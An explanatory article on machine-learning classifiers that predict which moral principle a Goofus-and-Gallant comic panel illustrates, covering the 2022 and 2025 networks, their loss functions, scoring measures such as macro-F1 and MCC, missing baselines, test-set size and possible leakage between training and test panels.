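A dataset could record how many people chose each principle for a panel, instead of marking one principle as correct. The studying panel might have 50 per cent for "be responsible", 35 per cent for "be compliant" and the rest spread over other principles. Training a classifier to predict these shares would penalise it only slightly for dividing its prediction between two popular answers, and more for giving a high probability to an answer that nobody chose.

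A distribution of answers suits these labels because they record which principle observers would cite, and if observers differ, the difference is part of the answer. A distribution would also distinguish the studying panel from one where nearly everybody agrees, which a single label hides. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* compares judges with the distribution of human answers, without assuming a hidden true label behind it.

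The main objection is that some of the variation is error. A worker who misreads "be compliant" or clicks at random adds a vote that no model should learn to predict. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), who study the labelling of emotion and morality, think that variation often reflects reasonable differences of interpretation, but stress the need to separate these from mistakes. A single label would also make sense if the task were to recover a particular lesson the strip's writers had in mind, because a reader who named another principle would have missed the point. But neither team asked the writers, and a lesson about studying could easily include both responsibility and obedience.

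A more practical objection is the cost of collecting enough answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose "be responsible" for a panel. With three workers, all three would choose it 22 per cent of the time, and one or none would choose it 35 per cent of the time, so three answers are a poor guide to the true share. With 25 people, as in the 2022 ranking, the standard error is still about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take 96 people per panel, or nearly 79,000 responses for all 819 panels.

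The distribution also depends on who answers. American crowd workers, parents of young children and the children themselves might answer differently, and a large sample from one group would not represent the others. A single label has the same problem, but readers may overlook it more easily when they see a precise-looking percentage.

These objections are good reasons not to treat a rough distribution as exact, but they don't justify discarding the answers. Anyone who needs a single label can derive it from the individual votes, which are lost if only the label is kept. GPT-4o's two labels record that a panel can have more than one good answer, but not how many people would choose each. For 400 of the panels, the crowd workers' original choices would give at least a first indication of that.

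## How the classifiers are built and trained

Once every panel had a reference label, the researchers trained a network to predict it. In 2022, Al Nahian and colleagues combined a pretrained text model with a pretrained image model and added new layers that map their output to one of the principles. The 2025 classifier uses a single pretrained text model with a much simpler final stage.

### One panel through the 2022 network

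Take the panel in which a boy puts salad on the plate of his friend on crutches. The network receives the picture, the scene description, the caption (here an invented one, "He helps his friend get lunch") and the compliance information. It processes them as follows:

1. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, turns the scene description into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same for the caption. It gives every piece of the text its own vector and repeatedly updates each one using the others. The network keeps only the vector of a marker at the start of the text, which serves as a summary of the whole.
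2. A Vision Transformer does the same for the picture, which it cuts into small squares and handles much as DistilBERT handles words.
3. Each of the three vectors passes through its own projection layer, which reshapes it.
4. The network joins the three results end to end and passes them through another projection layer.
5. It appends the compliance vector, which records whether the panel counts as followed or violated.
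6. A final linear layer gives each principle a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In symbols, with a semicolon for joining vectors end to end:

hₛ = DistilBERT(scene), hₐ = DistilBERT(caption), hᵥ = ViT(picture)

zₛ = Projₛ(hₛ), zₐ = Projₐ(hₐ), zᵥ = Projᵥ(hᵥ)

m = Proj([zₛ ; zₐ ; zᵥ])

ℓ = W[m ; c] + b

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here c is the compliance vector, ℓₖ is the score of principle k, pₖ is its probability, and W and b are numbers that the network learns.

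Each projection layer contains two linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs. An activation function follows each one; without these functions, two linear layers could compute nothing that a single one could not. Dropout then sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one of them, and layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard average and spread. The text-only version of the network omits the picture and its projection layer.

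Suppose the list contains only three principles and m has only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.5. If (1, 0) stands for "followed", the final layer receives (1.2, 0.5, 1, 0). The weights in this table are invented, and b is zero.

| Principle | Weights | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistiveness | 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 52% |
| Cooperation | 0.5, 0.8, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 29% |
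| Friendliness | 0.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 19% |

The score for assistiveness, for instance, is 1.0 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The network would output "assistiveness".

Changing the compliance information in the example to "violated", or (0, 1), lowers the score for assistiveness by 0.2 and raises the score for friendliness by 0.3. The same change would shift the scores for every other panel by the same amounts, because the compliance vector enters only at the last layer. The network can therefore learn that some principles are more common in Goofus's panels than in Gallant's, but it cannot learn to interpret a caption differently depending on which boy it describes.

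### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. The 2022 paper doesn't name its loss, but the usual choice for a network that ends in a softmax is cross-entropy:

L = −ln p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the network gave to the reference label. If that label is "assistiveness", the loss is −ln 0.52, or 0.65. If it is "friendliness", the loss is 1.65. A confident wrong answer gives a much higher loss, such as 4.6 when the network gives the reference label a probability of 1 per cent.

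To reduce the loss, the training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For cross-entropy, this rate of change is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the reference label and 0 for the others. With "assistiveness" as the label, the three values are −0.48, 0.29 and 0.19, so the algorithm raises the first score and lowers the other two by changing each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, one update to the weights in the table raises the probability of assistiveness from 52 to 57 per cent and reduces the loss to 0.56. The algorithm also passes corrections back to the earlier layers, and repeats the process over the whole training set, usually several times.

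This loss depends only on the probability of the reference label, so it treats "cooperation" as no closer to "assistiveness" than "cleanliness" is. If the dataset recorded how many people had chosen each label, a more general version could use those shares:

L = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

where qₖ is the share of people who chose principle k. If 60 per cent chose assistiveness and 40 per cent cooperation, the loss in the example would be 0.89, and the network could reduce it by moving probability from friendliness to the other two.

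Al Nahian and colleagues also omit the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They don't say whether training changed DistilBERT and the Vision Transformer or only the new layers on top, which matters a lot with 617 training panels. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives all these settings for a similar task, and the results of three runs that differed only in their random seeds. Al Nahian and colleagues report one figure for each network, so readers can't tell how much it would vary with retraining, and that variation can be large when the training set is small.

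### The 2025 classifier

For the 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues fine-tuned BertForSequenceClassification, a ready-made program that adds a single classification layer to BERT. If h is BERT's summary vector for the text, the program computes:

p = softmax(W · tanh(Vh + d) + b)

Tanh squeezes each number into the range −1 to 1. V and d come from BERT's pretraining, while W and b are new and have one row for each of the 27 principles.

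The team also tried adding its own layers to BERT and to the Vision Transformer when classifying panels as acceptable or unacceptable. The ready-made programs did slightly better, which the team attributes to their classification layers having been pretrained on ample data. The scores correspond to 113 correct panels against 110 for text and 112 against 109 for images, so the differences may be due to chance. The team's explanation is also doubtful, because the final layer normally starts from random numbers when the labels are new.

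The paper says that the principle classifier receives the scene description, the action description and the compliance information, but not how it combines them. BERT accepts only one text or a pair of texts, so the three inputs had to be combined somehow. The team may have joined them into one string, with "followed" or "violated" as an ordinary word. BERT could then relate that word to the rest of the text at every layer, so the compliance information could affect how it interprets the caption. This would not be possible if the team instead appended the compliance information as a vector after BERT had processed the text, as in 2022. The order of the inputs might also matter, because programs often cut long inputs at a fixed length. If the scene description came first and the limit was low, some panels would have lost part of their caption.

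It is also unclear which label the classifier was trained on. Each panel has two reference labels, but ordinary cross-entropy uses one. If the team used only Principle 1, training penalised the classifier for answering "be compliant" on a panel labelled "be responsible" first and "be compliant" second, although relaxed scoring later accepts either. The trained classifier matched Principle 1 on just over half of the test panels.

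### Results of the 2022 networks

The 2022 scores are much lower, but they are for different labels. In this table, the figures for always choosing the most common training label are calculated from the published number of panels under each label. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 155.

| | 13 principles | 8 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest training label | 17.4% (27) | 20.0% (31) |
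| Text and picture | 27.1% (42) | 33.5% (52) |
| Text only | 32.3% (50) | 34.8% (54) |

Both networks learned something from the panels. The text-only network got almost twice as many right as a program that always answers "friendliness", the most common label on the list of 13 principles. Adding the picture made the results worse. With 13 principles, the network got eight fewer panels right, and with eight principles it got two fewer.

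The text-only network got four more panels right with the shorter list, but so did the program that always gives the most common answer, which on that list is "sensibleness". The network therefore leads by 23 panels with either list. Al Nahian and colleagues say that overall accuracy did not rise much, though they think merging related principles helped the network tell principles apart.

The results for individual principles don't support this. Of the 155 test panels, 73 have one of the merged labels. The text-only network got 24 of these right both before and after the merger, even though confusing caution with patience, for example, no longer counted as a mistake. The whole gain came from the 82 panels whose labels had stayed the same, where it got 30 right instead of 26. A change of that size could easily come from training the network a second time.

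The longer list left some principles with very few examples. The last column of the next table shows how often people put the reference label first when they ranked principles for one panel of each kind.

| Principle | Training panels | Test panels | Correct, text only | Correct, text and picture | People's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 103 | 27 | 11 | 10 | 36% |
| Respect | 85 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
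| Cleanliness | 64 | 21 | 11 | 10 | 0% |
| Attentiveness | 60 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 32% |
| Politeness | 53 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 28% |
| Cooperation | 49 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 16% |
| Humility | 35 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| Assistiveness | 35 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| Patience | 34 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Law-abiding | 32 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Self-care | 29 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Caution | 27 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 32% |
| Sensibleness | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8% |

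Al Nahian and colleagues blame the low accuracy for some principles on the small number of training panels. That is probably true of sensibleness, which had 11. But the text-only network got seven of the ten caution panels right after training on 27 examples, and only two of the 21 respect panels after training on 85. Across the 13 principles, the correlation between the number of training panels and accuracy is only 0.07. The accuracy figures are rough, since one more correct answer on patience would raise its accuracy from 25 to 50 per cent. Still, some principles seem easier to recognise for reasons other than the number of examples. Captions about caution may share more words (helmets, roads, hot stoves) than captions about respect.

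### Did the networks beat people?

The 2022 paper bases its claim that its models outperformed humans on two different kinds of average. The human average weights every principle equally, while the network's average weights every test panel equally, so friendliness, with 27 panels, counts more than 13 times as much as sensibleness, with two.

The text-only network scores well above people whichever way the human results are averaged. When every principle counts equally, the network scores 29.7 per cent and people score 16.3 per cent. Weighting the human results by the number of test panels raises them only to 18.1 per cent. The network that also had the picture drops to 21.9 per cent when every principle counts equally, and its lead of less than six points over people could be due to chance.

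Cleanliness and assistiveness together account for about three fifths of the text-only network's lead over people. Without those two principles, the network averages 25 per cent and people average 19 per cent. People did better than the network on five principles, including patience and attentiveness.

Averaging can't remove other differences. The paper doesn't report how the network did on the 13 panels that people ranked, or whether those panels were in its training set. The network received the compliance information, but the only materials the paper mentions showing to people are the scene description and the quotation. People also had no labelled panels to learn from.

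A fairer experiment would first show people a few dozen labelled training panels, then give them the test panels with the same inputs the network received. The network might still do better.

### Fine-tuning or prompting

Instead of training a network, researchers can prompt a general-purpose language model, as the 2025 team did with GPT-4o to produce its labels. Harrison's slides show a prompt of this kind that defines every value in simple language. The definition of "be capable", for example, includes "never giving up when faced with challenges".

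The fine-tuned BERT doesn't receive these definitions or the names of the principles. During training, "be capable" is one of 27 numbered outputs, and the classifier learns about it only from the panels with that label. A developer could swap the names of two principles throughout the dataset and get the same accuracy. A prompted model relies on the names and definitions, so its accuracy should depend on how well they describe the way the annotators used the labels.

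In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this on 46 test sets from published language research, though not on the comic. They replaced each paper's own method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option in a question, and gave it the paper's label definitions but no examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but matched it on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels.

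On the 34 test sets where Jev scored lower, the most common reason, found in 18 of them, was a labelling convention that the label's name doesn't convey. In one dataset, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, but Jev interpreted the label literally. Conventions may explain less of the gap than this count suggests, because a language model helped to assign the causes and adding sentences that stated the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points. Still, the comic has a clear example in the 2022 list of eight, where a boy who says "please" is showing "humility", which a prompted model would be unlikely to guess.

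The study also shows what a dataset about the size of the comic's can add. With 500 training labels and some more for validation, fine-tuned models of the same general type as BERT closed a median 59 per cent of the gap between the bare prompt and the published method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of a much larger language model closed 97 per cent. LoRA leaves the model's existing weights W alone and learns a small correction:

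W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so for a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, training a rank-8 correction means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Šuppa and Kopčan ran LoRA only once on each of 13 tests, and they had chosen many of the tests because they were hard to do by prompting. Even so, the result suggests that the comic's 655 training panels could be enough to train a much better classifier than BERT.

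Fine-tuned models also mostly do better than prompted ones in studies of values and morals. Yeste and Rosso classified 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos by 19 of Schwartz's values. Their best single fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.320, compared with 0.238 for the best prompted one, though they prompted only small language models that fit on a home computer's graphics card. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models detected moral content in general reasonably well but were worse than fine-tuned ones at identifying the specific moral foundation, which is closer to naming a principle. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly found that prompted models did as well as a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but that most did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

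The advantage of fine-tuning may disappear on new kinds of text. In *MoVa* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was often worse at classifying morals in unfamiliar material after fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples than with prompting alone. Prompting was still best in 12 of 20 comparisons when fine-tuning used 30,000 examples. A classifier trained on about 600 comic panels could have the same trouble outside the comic, as the acceptability classifier did on *Plotto*.

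Cost and speed are also reasons to train a small model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-type models have one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency than prompting a large model. The difference hardly matters for 819 panels, but it would for an agent that had to check every action before taking it.

No model newer than GPT-4o appears to have a published score on this corpus. Running a current model on the 2025 test panels would be easy, but the 2022 labels would make a more independent test because they came from people rather than GPT-4o. The prompt would need to explain what the researchers included under each label.

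## How predictions are scored

The best principle classifier in the 2025 paper used only a panel's caption and its compliance information. Al Nahian and colleagues report that its predictions were right on 52.9 per cent of the test panels under strict scoring, which accepts only Principle 1, and on 74.8 per cent under relaxed scoring, which accepts either reference label. For the same predictions, macro-F1, which gives every principle equal weight, was only 19.2 per cent under strict and 36.1 per cent under relaxed scoring.

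### The measures on 20 invented panels

Suppose a test has 20 panels and three principles. "Be responsible" is common and "be polite" is rare. Each row of the table shows what a model answered for the panels with that row's reference label.

| Reference label | Answered "responsible" | Answered "compliant" | Answered "polite" | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be responsible | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Be compliant | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
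| Be polite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total answers | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. A program that always answered "be responsible" would get 70 per cent, so the model has learned less than its accuracy suggests.

The next measures treat each principle separately:

- Precision is the share of the model's answers of "be responsible" that were correct.
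- Recall is the share of the panels labelled "be responsible" for which the model gave that answer.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

| Principle | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be responsible | 13/17 = 0.76 | 13/14 = 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Be compliant | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Be polite | 0 (no answers) | 0/2 = 0 | 0 |
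| Unweighted average | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The last row gives macro-precision, macro-recall and macro-F1. The two politeness panels make up a tenth of the test but a third of each average, so missing both lowers the model's scores a lot. The program that always answers "be responsible" has a macro-F1 of only 0.27.

Some researchers instead calculate macro-F1 as the harmonic mean of macro-precision and macro-recall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. It also describes a 2023 competition on identifying human values behind arguments, in which one team developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula.

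The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the number of correct answers with the number expected from how often each label and each answer occurs. For several labels the formula is:

MCC = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the number of panels, c is the number of correct answers, tₖ is the number of panels with label k, and pₖ is the number of times the model answered k. In the example, the formula gives (300 − 250) / √(102 × 184), or 0.36. A perfect model scores 1, and *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) explains that 0 means no better than random prediction. A program that always gives the same answer also scores 0 by convention, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero.

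Relaxed scoring needs a second reference label for each panel. If the three panels on which the model confused responsibility with compliance have the other principle as their second label, as the studying panel does, the model gets 18 of 20 right, or 90 per cent. Macro-F1 uses only one reference label per panel, so a relaxed version needs a rule for choosing that label. One option is to use the model's answer whenever relaxed scoring accepts it, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.65.

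That method can hide a model's failure to use a label. If both politeness panels listed "be responsible" second, every answer would count as correct and no panel would still have the label "be polite". Software that averages only over the labels still in use would then report a perfect macro-F1 for a model that never answered "be polite". The 2025 paper doesn't explain how it calculated its relaxed F1.

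### High accuracy and low macro-F1

These are the published scores of the 2025 classifier that read only the caption and the compliance information:

| Measure | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 74.8% |
| Precision | 20.2% | 35.2% |
| Recall | 19.6% | 37.2% |
| F1 | 19.2% | 36.1% |
| MCC | 0.370 | 0.635 |

The paper calls the middle three measures precision, recall and F1-score without naming the type of average. They must be unweighted averages across the principles, because weighting each principle by its number of panels would make recall equal to accuracy, and recall is far lower. The strict F1 must also be the average of the separate F1 scores, because the harmonic mean of the strict precision and recall, 20.2 and 19.6, is 19.9, not the reported 19.2.

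Accuracy is the average of recall across principles, weighted by the number of panels under each. The classifier's accuracy was 52.9 per cent, but its recall averaged only 19.6 per cent when every principle counted equally, so it must have done much better on the common principles than on the rare ones. The gap was much smaller for the text-only network of 2022, which had an accuracy of 32.3 per cent and an unweighted average recall of 29.7 per cent.

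If the average covers all 27 principles, their strict F1 scores add up to about 5.2. For example, the classifier might have scored about 0.6 on nine principles and zero on the other 18. It probably did score zero on many principles, because a test set of this size would have only a few panels for many of the 27 labels. One correct answer on a principle with four panels gives a recall of 25 per cent, so an average below 20 per cent is hard to reach without many zeros.

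Some of those zeros might not reflect classifier errors, because a rare principle may have no panels in the test set. *Don't stop me now* (2026) sets a label's F1 to zero when the label appears in neither the reference labels nor the answers. Other software leaves such a label out of the average. The paper that reports the zeros doesn't state its convention or list the principles in its test set.

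Opitz shows that guessing without looking at the panel can give a macro-F1 of at most 1/n with n labels, or 3.7 per cent with 27. The classifier scored about five times that, so it may have learned something about the rarer principles despite its low macro-F1. But a developer who wants an agent to notice rudeness should not rely on the 52.9 per cent if politeness is one of the rare labels.

### The missing baseline

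The figure of 52.9 per cent is easier to interpret if we know how well a program would do by always giving the most common answer. The 2022 paper by Al Nahian and colleagues gives the number of panels under each principle, so readers can calculate that baseline for its networks. The 2025 paper gives neither the counts nor the baseline.

The published scores do set a lower limit. Write A for accuracy and e for the accuracy expected by chance if the classifier had given the same answers the same number of times but assigned them to panels at random. Cohen's kappa is then (A − e) / (1 − e). Opitz notes that kappa is never further from zero than MCC, so here kappa is at most 0.370. Rearranging gives:

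e ≥ (A − MCC) / (1 − MCC) = (0.529 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.370) = 0.252

Chance accuracy is an average of the labels' shares of the test set, weighted by how often the classifier gave each label, so the most common label's share must be at least as large as chance accuracy. If the team used the standard formula for MCC, a program that always gave the most common label would get at least 25 per cent of the test panels right, compared with 3.7 per cent for picking among 27 principles at random.

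The true baseline could be much higher, because the published accuracy and MCC would also fit a dataset in which the most common label covers nearly half of the panels. The classifier would then have got only a few more panels right than a constant answer would. With a baseline near 25 per cent, it would have got about twice as many right. Reporting the baseline in one extra line of the paper's table would show which case is closer to the truth.

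The same gap makes it hard to compare the two versions of the task. The score rose from 32 per cent with 13 principles in 2022 to 53 per cent with 27 in 2025. But the longer list made the task easier in one respect, because the most common principle covered at least 25 per cent of the test panels in 2025, compared with 17 per cent in 2022.

### What a second accepted answer adds

Relaxed scoring suits panels that have two good answers, but it makes guessing more successful. A program that picks one of the 27 principles at random has a 1/27 (3.7 per cent) chance of matching Principle 1 and a 2/27 (7.4 per cent) chance of matching either label.

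The increase can be much larger for a program that always gives the same answer. Suppose "be responsible" is Principle 1 for 30 per cent of panels and Principle 2 for another 25 per cent (invented figures). A program that always gives that answer would score 30 per cent under strict scoring and 55 per cent under relaxed scoring. Broad principles are especially likely to be a second label because they fit so many actions.

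Relaxed scoring, which also accepts Principle 2, gave the 2025 classifier 34 more correct panels. These were 47 per cent of the 73 panels on which it had missed Principle 1. A program choosing at random among the remaining 26 principles would have matched Principle 2 on about 4 per cent of them. The classifier may have recognised a second principle that was at issue, or it may have fallen back on a common answer that often happened to be Principle 2. Applying relaxed scoring to the baseline that always gives the same answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

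The 2022 study used top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the reference label is among the k principles that the model ranks highest. This is lenient in a different way from relaxed scoring, which allows one guess but accepts either of two labels. With 13 principles to choose from, the text-only network scored 32.3 per cent for its first choice, 48.4 per cent for its top two and 52.9 per cent for its top three.

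These figures also need a baseline. A program could ignore the panel and always rank the three most common training labels (friendliness, respect and cleanliness) first, second and third. From the published counts, it would get these results on the 155 test panels:

| | Network | Same ranking every time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Top two | 75 | 48 | 27 |
| Top three | 82 | 69 | 13 |

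The network's top-three accuracy is its highest score, but also the one with the smallest lead over a program that never reads a caption.

### Recovering the size of the test set

The 2025 paper's summary of its datasets lists 164 test panels for principle classification, but the published accuracies don't fit that number. With 164 panels, 86 correct answers would be 52.44 per cent and 87 would be 53.05 per cent, so no whole number of correct answers gives the reported 52.90. With 155 panels, both scores fit:

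- 82 / 155 = 52.90 per cent (strict)
- 116 / 155 = 74.84 per cent (relaxed)

Only a test set of 155 panels, among sizes below 300, gives both the strict and relaxed scores. A set of 159 would also fit the relaxed score, but not the strict score of 52.90. The other accuracies for models trained on the 819 panels, including those for judging acceptability, also fit 155. The method can be checked on the larger text collection, for which the paper lists 555 test panels. The two classifiers fine-tuned on that collection scored 94.05 and 93.69 per cent, which correspond to 522 and 520 of the 555 panels.

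All this is calculated from published figures, and the paper itself does not mention 155. In 2022, however, the team had 772 labelled panels and kept 155 for testing. A fifth of 772 is 155 and a fifth of 819 is 164, both rounded up. The 2025 experiments may have used a collection of the earlier size, while the summary describes the final one. In that case, the classifier trained on about 617 panels, not 655. Alternatively, nine panels may have been dropped from the test for some other reason.

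The difference hardly affects how precise the scores are. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for an accuracy A measured on n panels is:

1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.529 × 0.471 / 155) = 0.079

The margin is therefore about 8 points either way for the strict score, giving a range from 45 to 61 per cent, and about 7 points for the relaxed score. With 164 panels, the strict margin would still be 7.6 points.

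*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this formula is unreliable for small test sets. Using it here does little harm, because Wilson's interval, which behaves better with small samples, gives almost the same range. The paper also warns that the formula does not apply to F-scores, which matters more here. If a principle has only one test panel, a single correct answer can raise its F1 from zero to one, and so raise the macro-F1 over 27 principles by 3.7 points, but it raises accuracy by only 0.6 points. The macro-F1 of 19.2 per cent is reported for only one selection of test panels and could change considerably with another.

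### Matched panels in training and test

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in which panels ended up in the test, not for the possibility that the test was too easy because the classifier had been trained on half of the strip a test panel came from.

Putting one panel of a strip in the training set and the other in the test set can cause what machine learning researchers call leakage. The two panels show the same situation and may share a reference label, as "be responsible" could fit both Goofus and Gallant in the studying example. A classifier trained on the Goofus panel can learn that captions with the words "studying" and "television" go with "be responsible". It can then give the right answer for Gallant without having learned anything that would help with a new situation.

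If a developer holds out a fifth of the panels at random, ignoring which strip they come from, each test panel's partner has about an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. With 155 test panels, about 124 would have a partner there. How much this helps the classifier depends on how often partners share a label, which the papers don't report. If partners shared Principle 1 in 60 per cent of strips (an invented figure), a program that looked up the partner's label would get about 48 per cent of the test panels right, without counting any correct guesses on the rest. The classifier's strict score was 52.9 per cent.

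In the acceptability task, the partner always has the opposite label, so a classifier that relied on shared words would often be wrong. Leakage could therefore lower scores on that task, while raising them on the principles task.

Neither of the two papers on classifying principles says that the team kept both panels of a strip in the same set when splitting the data. The 2022 paper mentions only "holding out 20%", and the 2025 paper gives only the sizes of the sets.

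The precision and recall published in 2025 for acceptability fit a test set in which 91 panels have one label and 64 have the other. Each complete strip supplies one panel of each kind, so a test set of whole strips would be evenly divided. At least 27 of the test panels must therefore have lacked their partner. A split that ignored strips seems a more likely explanation than partners missing from the collection. The principle classifier's test set was the same size and may have contained the same panels. In the test set for the larger text collection, the two labels occur 278 and 277 times, which fits a split by strip and a random split with balanced labels equally well.

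Retraining the principle classifier with both panels of every strip on the same side of the split would show whether leakage raised its score. The team would keep all other settings the same, repeat the training with several random splits of each kind, and compare the average scores. If the classifier scored about 53 per cent with both kinds of split, leakage would not be a concern. If keeping the panels together lowered its score towards that of always giving the most common answer, much of the published accuracy would have come from recognising situations.

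Cross-validation would make better use of so few panels. The developer divides the strips into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. All 819 panels then contribute to the score, which reduces the margin of error from about 8 points to between 3.4 and 4.8. The upper figure applies if the classifier always gets both panels of a strip right or both wrong, because the second panel then adds no information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction for related test items and warns that omitting it can make the margins too narrow.

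An easier check would use the existing answers to compare accuracy on the test panels whose partners were in training with accuracy on the rest. But with about 124 panels in one group and 31 in the other, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points, so the check would detect only a very large effect. Even a split by strip may leave some overlap, because a monthly comic that has run for decades is bound to repeat subjects such as homework and washing hands. Training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones would not remove those repeats, but it would show how well the classifier does on strips written after its training examples appeared.

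## What the scene and the compliance information contribute

A boy puts salad on another boy's plate. If the other boy is on crutches and has no free hand, the act follows a principle of helpfulness. If the other boy has just said that he doesn't like salad, the issue is closer to respect for other people's wishes. If the salad tongs have been on the floor, the issue is cleanliness. The action description could be the same in all three cases, so a model that reads only the action cannot tell which principle applies. Compliance information would help a little, because knowing that the act was a violation rules out the case with the crutches, but it doesn't separate the unwanted salad from the dirty tongs.

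### The scene comparison of 2025

To test what the scene description adds, Al Nahian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT twice, once with the caption and compliance information and once with the scene description as well. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 155 panels each version got right, calculated from the scores.

| | Without the scene | With the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 52.9% (82) | 52.3% (81) |
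| Relaxed accuracy | 74.8% (116) | 74.8% (116) |
| Strict macro-F1 | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Relaxed macro-F1 | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Strict MCC | 0.370 | 0.359 |
| Relaxed MCC | 0.635 | 0.637 |

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the version without the scene did better under both kinds of scoring. They suggest that the scene descriptions, which are much longer than the captions, contain a lot of irrelevant detail that makes it harder for the model to focus.

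The scores don't show that including the scene lowers performance. Strict accuracy differs by one panel, relaxed accuracy is identical, and relaxed MCC is slightly higher with the scene. Macro-F1 has the largest gaps, at 2.3 and 3.3 points, but a single panel with a rare label can change that score by more.

The scores also do not rule out an effect from adding the scene. If the scene corrected 15 answers and made 16 others wrong (invented figures that fit the scores), the 95 per cent margin on the difference would be about 7 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from a loss of nearly 8 points to a gain of more than 6. Retraining either version could also easily change the result by more than one panel.

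The distraction explanation has the same weakness, because there may be no loss to explain. The scene might also add little for other reasons. Many captions are clear without it, such as the one about studying before watching television. The scene descriptions also partly repeat the captions, because the instructions asked workers to describe actions as well as objects and faces. For example, the salad bar text already mentions serving. It also describes the boy serving the salad as wobbling, which may be a mistake, since the other boy is on crutches. Finally, about 600 training panels may be too few for BERT to learn which details matter.

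GPT-4o generated the reference labels from prompts that included the scene descriptions. If the descriptions had influenced many of those labels, a classifier that also received the descriptions should have had an advantage. The team could measure this influence directly by rerunning the labelling prompt without the descriptions and counting how many labels change.

Two comparisons could also test whether irrelevant detail is a distraction. If it is, a short description containing only the relevant facts (one boy is on crutches) should work better than the full text, and a description from a different panel should do at least as much harm as the right one.

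### Context in political texts

*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, which gives some idea of what to expect. It tested how well models identify which of 19 Schwartz values a sentence expresses, using 14,569 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. The models saw the sentence alone, with up to two sentences on either side, or with the surrounding document. One model, DeBERTa, is a newer relative of BERT and was trained on the task, and its scores are averages over three training runs. The other models were prompted without training on the task.

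| Macro-F1 | Sentence alone | With neighbouring sentences | With the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, trained | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa large, trained | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 12B, prompted | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen 72B, prompted | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral 123B, prompted | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

The document helped both trained models in every run. It lowered the scores of all three prompted models, though only slightly for Mistral, and Yeste and Rosso attribute this to unrelated content and longer prompts. Extra text may therefore distract some models, but the comic's classifier is a trained model, like the two that benefited. Those two, however, had 44,758 training sentences, nearly 70 times as many examples as the comic provides, so they had a much better chance to learn what to look for. The large DeBERTa did worse with neighbouring sentences,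 which is a reason not to conclude too much from one model.

Many answers can also change even when the overall score changes little. Adding the document changed the smaller DeBERTa's set of labels for 52.8 per cent of sentences. Of the changed sets, 25 per cent became exactly right, 18 per cent stopped being right, and most of the rest were wrong both before and after. The comic's two classifiers may also disagree on many panels, although their totals differ by one.

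The study also used the kind of control that the comic comparison lacks, though for a different input. The smaller DeBERTa's score rose from 0.285 to 0.314 when it received short explanations of the values along with the document, and to 0.311 when the explanations were picked at random. Without the random version, readers would naturally have attributed nearly all of the gain to the relevance of the explanations.

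### Tests that need the scene

Many captions are clear on their own, so the comic is a weak test of whether a model can use a scene. In several newer datasets, the answer depends on the scene.

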